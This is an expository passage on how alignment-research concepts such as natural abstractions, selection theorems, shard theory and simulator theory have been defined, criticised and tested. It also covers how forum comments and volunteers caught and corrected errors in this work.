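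All three needed a program to work out what information distant parts of a simulation carry about each other, and the calculation was far too large. If a chair consists of 100 patches of wood and each patch can be in 10 states, a full table of probabilities needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth's method worked for linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes, and he hoped to treat chaotic systems as roughly linear over short stretches. He explained in a progress report on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* why this failed. A chaotic system moves far away and later returns almost to where it started, and one short stretch of its path doesn't show what information will be lost over the whole loop. After six months he had the Telephone Theorem but no experiments.

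Natural latents can be tested more simply, by picking a candidate inside a network and checking the two conditions directly. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of a network that has learned to predict the rolls of a biased die. If some directions in its activations mediate between the first 100 rolls and the next 100, and can be estimated from either batch alone, they encode the die's bias, up to relabelling.

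A reader of another post asked how this would work in Llama, Meta's language model. The answer was to find a candidate by any method and then check the conditions. The reader then asked whether the check would use sampled data or an analysis of how the network calculates. The reply was that this was still "a big open question". The choice matters because a sample can miss a rare input on which a latent changes its meaning.

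A negative result would also be hard to interpret. Every latent meets the conditions with some error, and the theory sets no limit on how large that error can be before a latent stops being natural. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that everyday concepts such as cars and trees are built from several latents that are natural under different conditions. If a network's activations for "tree" failed the basic test, a defender could say that trees need a more complicated test.

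One reader asked what would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if systems that haven't converged didn't count. Another suggested testing for convergence by comparing systems' predictions and recommendations. The reply was that the hypothesis concerns the systems' internal structures, and that it was unclear which intelligent systems it covers. Until someone settles which ones it covers, a defender can claim that any counterexample falls outside its scope.

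*Contrapositive Natural Abstraction* proposed a method that might have settled the natural abstraction hypothesis. The method would start with a version of the hypothesis so general that it is false and narrow it until it is true. Each counterexample would help mark the boundary between the false and true versions. The author later added a note saying their interests had shifted substantially.

In a comment on *Natural Abstractions*, Kosoy suggested a different way to connect the mathematics to real networks. She argued that if all minds are supposed to learn the same concepts, researchers should study which concepts a learner can acquire with limited data and computation. She also conjectured that two infra-Bayesian physicalists in the same universe, with similar information, would come to believe in the same world. But they might express that belief in completely different internal terms,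 so even a proof would not show that they share concepts, which is what natural abstractions are about.

### Breaking a selection theorem

Adam Shimi, who studied how different kinds of alignment research produce knowledge, analysed selection theorems by asking how each step could go wrong. The selection pressure may be a process, such as evolution or training, or just a criterion, such as "never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose". A criterion makes the proof easier, because a mathematician can start from the desired conclusion and look for a condition that implies it. But anyone who applies the theorem then needs a separate reason to think some real process enforces that condition. Assuming a wider class of environments also makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply.

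When Shimi wrote, the existing theorems constrained only what agents do or can do, while Wentworth wanted to know how they are built. Shimi thought that theorems about structure could only give probabilities, since any selection process will sometimes produce an unusual system that succeeds. A typical result would be that most successful systems have a separate world model. Critics could challenge this by showing that training easily finds successful systems without one, or that real training and the idealised process in the proof favour different systems.

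Shimi had no procedure for the last step, working out what a proven condition means in a particular real system, and thought that most applications of theorems go wrong there. For example, if researchers searched a language model and found no world model, the DeepMind theorem on world models would still be true. They could conclude that the language model violates one of the theorem's assumptions, perhaps because it can't see the whole state of its environment, or that it encodes the world in a form they failed to recognise.

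### Trying to define a shard

Udell and Noosphere89 define shards about as broadly as Pope and Turner did in their reference entry on the Alignment Forum, so almost any habit still counts as one. *Unpacking Shard Theory as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* argues that Pope and Turner had mostly been developing a language in which someone might later state a theory. In Pope and Turner's main essay, "value" could replace "shard" with very little change in meaning. Calling shard theory a language need not be a criticism, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams are also a language, and researchers use them to state claims that evidence can refute, such as that smoking causes cancer.

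Turner replied that calling the framework "shard theory" may have been a mistake, since it was not yet ready for precise predictions. He did informally predict that an agent that learns to solve mazes in which the exit is red and always in the right half should acquire two skills, heading right and heading for red things. In a new maze, it should use either or both, depending on what it sees. The mouse in the maze study behaved roughly like this, but a network that most researchers would describe without shards might do the same.

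*Operationalizing the Definition of a Shard* gives the most concrete definition so far. Reinforcement learning slightly changes a network's weights each time it rewards or penalises the network. The proposal is to collect many of these changes and train a sparse autoencoder to break them into recurring patterns. Each pattern would be a shard, and the rewards in the training episodes where it appears would be the "similar" rewards that produced it. Researchers could then remove one pattern from the weights and see whether a single habit disappears.

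Size is the main obstacle, because each change contains a number for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, one change takes up 14 gigabytes, and 100,000 changes take up 1.4 million. The autoencoder would be enormous too, and the changes may not break down into a few patterns. The proposal suggests using only some of the weights, keeping only recent changes, and compressing the autoencoder. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning changes language models very sparsely, which would make simple patterns more likely. It only suggests that someone should try this, and its author calls the choice of definitions somewhat arbitrary.

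Other attempts avoid the question of what a shard is made of. *A Framework and Open Questions for Game Theoretic Shard Modeling* treats shards as players whose bidding power depends on the context. It suggests finding them in a network by looking for the places that are most active in the contexts where each shard should be strongest. One reader could not see how this would test the theory. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* tested a narrower claim, that cheese affects the mouse's decisions only within a certain area around the cheese. An experiment can refute that claim, although a different theory could also predict it.

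### Trying to define a simulator

Bereska and Gavves summarize simulator theory as the claim that a model trained to predict text "will simulate the causal processes underlying the text creation if optimized sufficiently strongly". Because of the condition at the end, almost no result could disprove the claim. If a model predicts a chemist's notes without simulating the chemistry, a defender can say that it needed more training.

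One forum writer expressed the theory as the formula for an ideal predictor, which averages over everyone who might have written the text. A reader asked whether this was a claim about the network's internal workings, the statistics of real text, the processes that produce text, or the world. Each claim would need different evidence. The formula alone can't be proved wrong, because any set of probabilities for text can be written as such an average, even if the average includes only one imaginary writer.

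A seminar on janus's theory tried to use the mathematics of physical systems that change over time. *Simulators Seminar Sequence 2: Semiotic Physics* (2023) begins with a language model that can write only 0 and 1, as if reporting coin flips. Its sequences ended in 0 much more often than in 1, and after four or five identical results it tended to keep repeating them. The post then defines each word or word fragment as a state and each text as a trajectory, and tries to prove that the probability of any given text approaches zero as the text gets longer.

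As first posted, this was false. Suppose that after n zeros in a row, a model gives another zero a probability of 1 − 1/(n + 1)². The chance that a run never ends, once it has begun, is then

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2.

The corrected version assumes that no continuation has a probability above 1 − ε, for some fixed ε above zero. If ε is 0.01, a text of 1,000 fragments has a probability of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The same limit applies to anything that produces random text under this assumption, so it can't support or refute the idea that language models are simulators.

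Readers also objected to the definitions. The last fragment may be enough to describe the state of a coin, but someone writing out the digits of pi needs to know how far they have got. Even the whole text gives only a partial view of the situation, since a model can tell a story about a princess without mentioning the colour of her dress. A simulacrum also isn't the same as a text, because one character can appear in many texts. janus compared simulacra to "things", a category that includes a person, part of a person and two people. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it gives researchers no way to count simulacra or tell where one ends.

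The correction to the seminar post changed its mathematics but not its definitions. The reader who raised most of these objections would accept that GPT can act as a simulator but not that it is one. Simmons's later definition supports this cautious version. It applies to one system and one observer at a time, which makes the claim testable, but the claim is no longer the general statement about language models that made janus's theory attractive.

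### How precise should early work be?

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that researchers should make their claims precise soon after introducing an idea, because this helps them find mistakes. Critics can refute a precise claim with a single counterexample, instead of having to refute every version of a vague claim that its author might have meant.

Wentworth answered in a comment that academia rewards work that is easy to defend, so researchers add formal details that fit reality badly just to complete a proof. One of the three reviewers admitted adding material to academic papers only for this reason, but also saw a danger in constantly thinking about important problems without ever reaching a usable result. *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy* makes the more general point that methods that work in one field may not work in another. On this view, holding a new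 science to the standards of a mature one could stop it from developing.

The history of natural latents offers evidence both for and against formalizing early. Wentworth abandoned his early definition of redundancy, so careful proofs about it would have been largely wasted. But he later admitted that systems with finitely many parts were harder to handle than he had expected, and trying to state his claims exactly would have revealed this sooner. Critics could find the flaw in the later proof about stochastic latents because it was exact enough to check line by line.

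A reader of Wentworth and Lorell objected that the theory of natural latents started from the conclusion that dogs are things and worked backwards, whereas people arrived at entropy by trying to explain the observation that heat moves things. This comparison suggests that researchers should keep using their concepts to explain measurements, as engineers did with steam engines, rather than demand precision from the start. Loose concepts are much less risky when used this way. Shard theory researchers had the maze network to explain, but the early work on natural abstractions had almost nothing comparable.

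### Comments, bounties and volunteers

The forums have no referees, so a mistake stays in a post until a reader points it out. Readers identified the false propositions in the seminar post in comments, but the authors took seven weeks to correct them. Before they did, one mathematician wrote that it would be embarrassing to show colleagues the post and admit to taking it seriously. The exchange is public, so later readers can see the errors and the corrections.

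Wentworth relied openly on volunteers. In his post on redundant information he set some mathematical details aside, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". The 2023 reviewers noted that no one had done so, and they wrote the first full proof of the Telephone Theorem themselves, about a year and a half after he published the theorem. The $500 bounty for the conjecture about latents did not bring in a proof.

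The most useful volunteers turned general claims into small examples. Wentworth had argued that markets model intelligence better than single agents do because markets can pass up certain gains without having circular preferences. Nate Soares illustrated this with two people. A stranger offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The stranger then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses. Both deals together would have made each of them $2 richer. Soares pointed out that sensible people would take both deals and share the gains, or agree, before knowing whom such offers would favour, to accept them. The couple choosing a flat could likewise agree that whoever gains from a move does more of the housework.

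Soares needed several attempts to arrive at the point, but Wentworth seemed to accept it immediately. Soares had not seen anyone else do this with Wentworth's claims. He also spent much of a 36-hour journey questioning Wentworth about natural abstractions, but could not reduce that theory to an example small enough to refute.

A forum also has no editor who must eventually reach a decision. One of the 2023 reviewers later observed that people were discussing natural abstractions much less. The reviewer guessed that this was because Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored newcomers, and because other kinds of safety research had become more exciting. Many people may also have grown more pessimistic without saying why, in which case Wentworth had no chance to respond.
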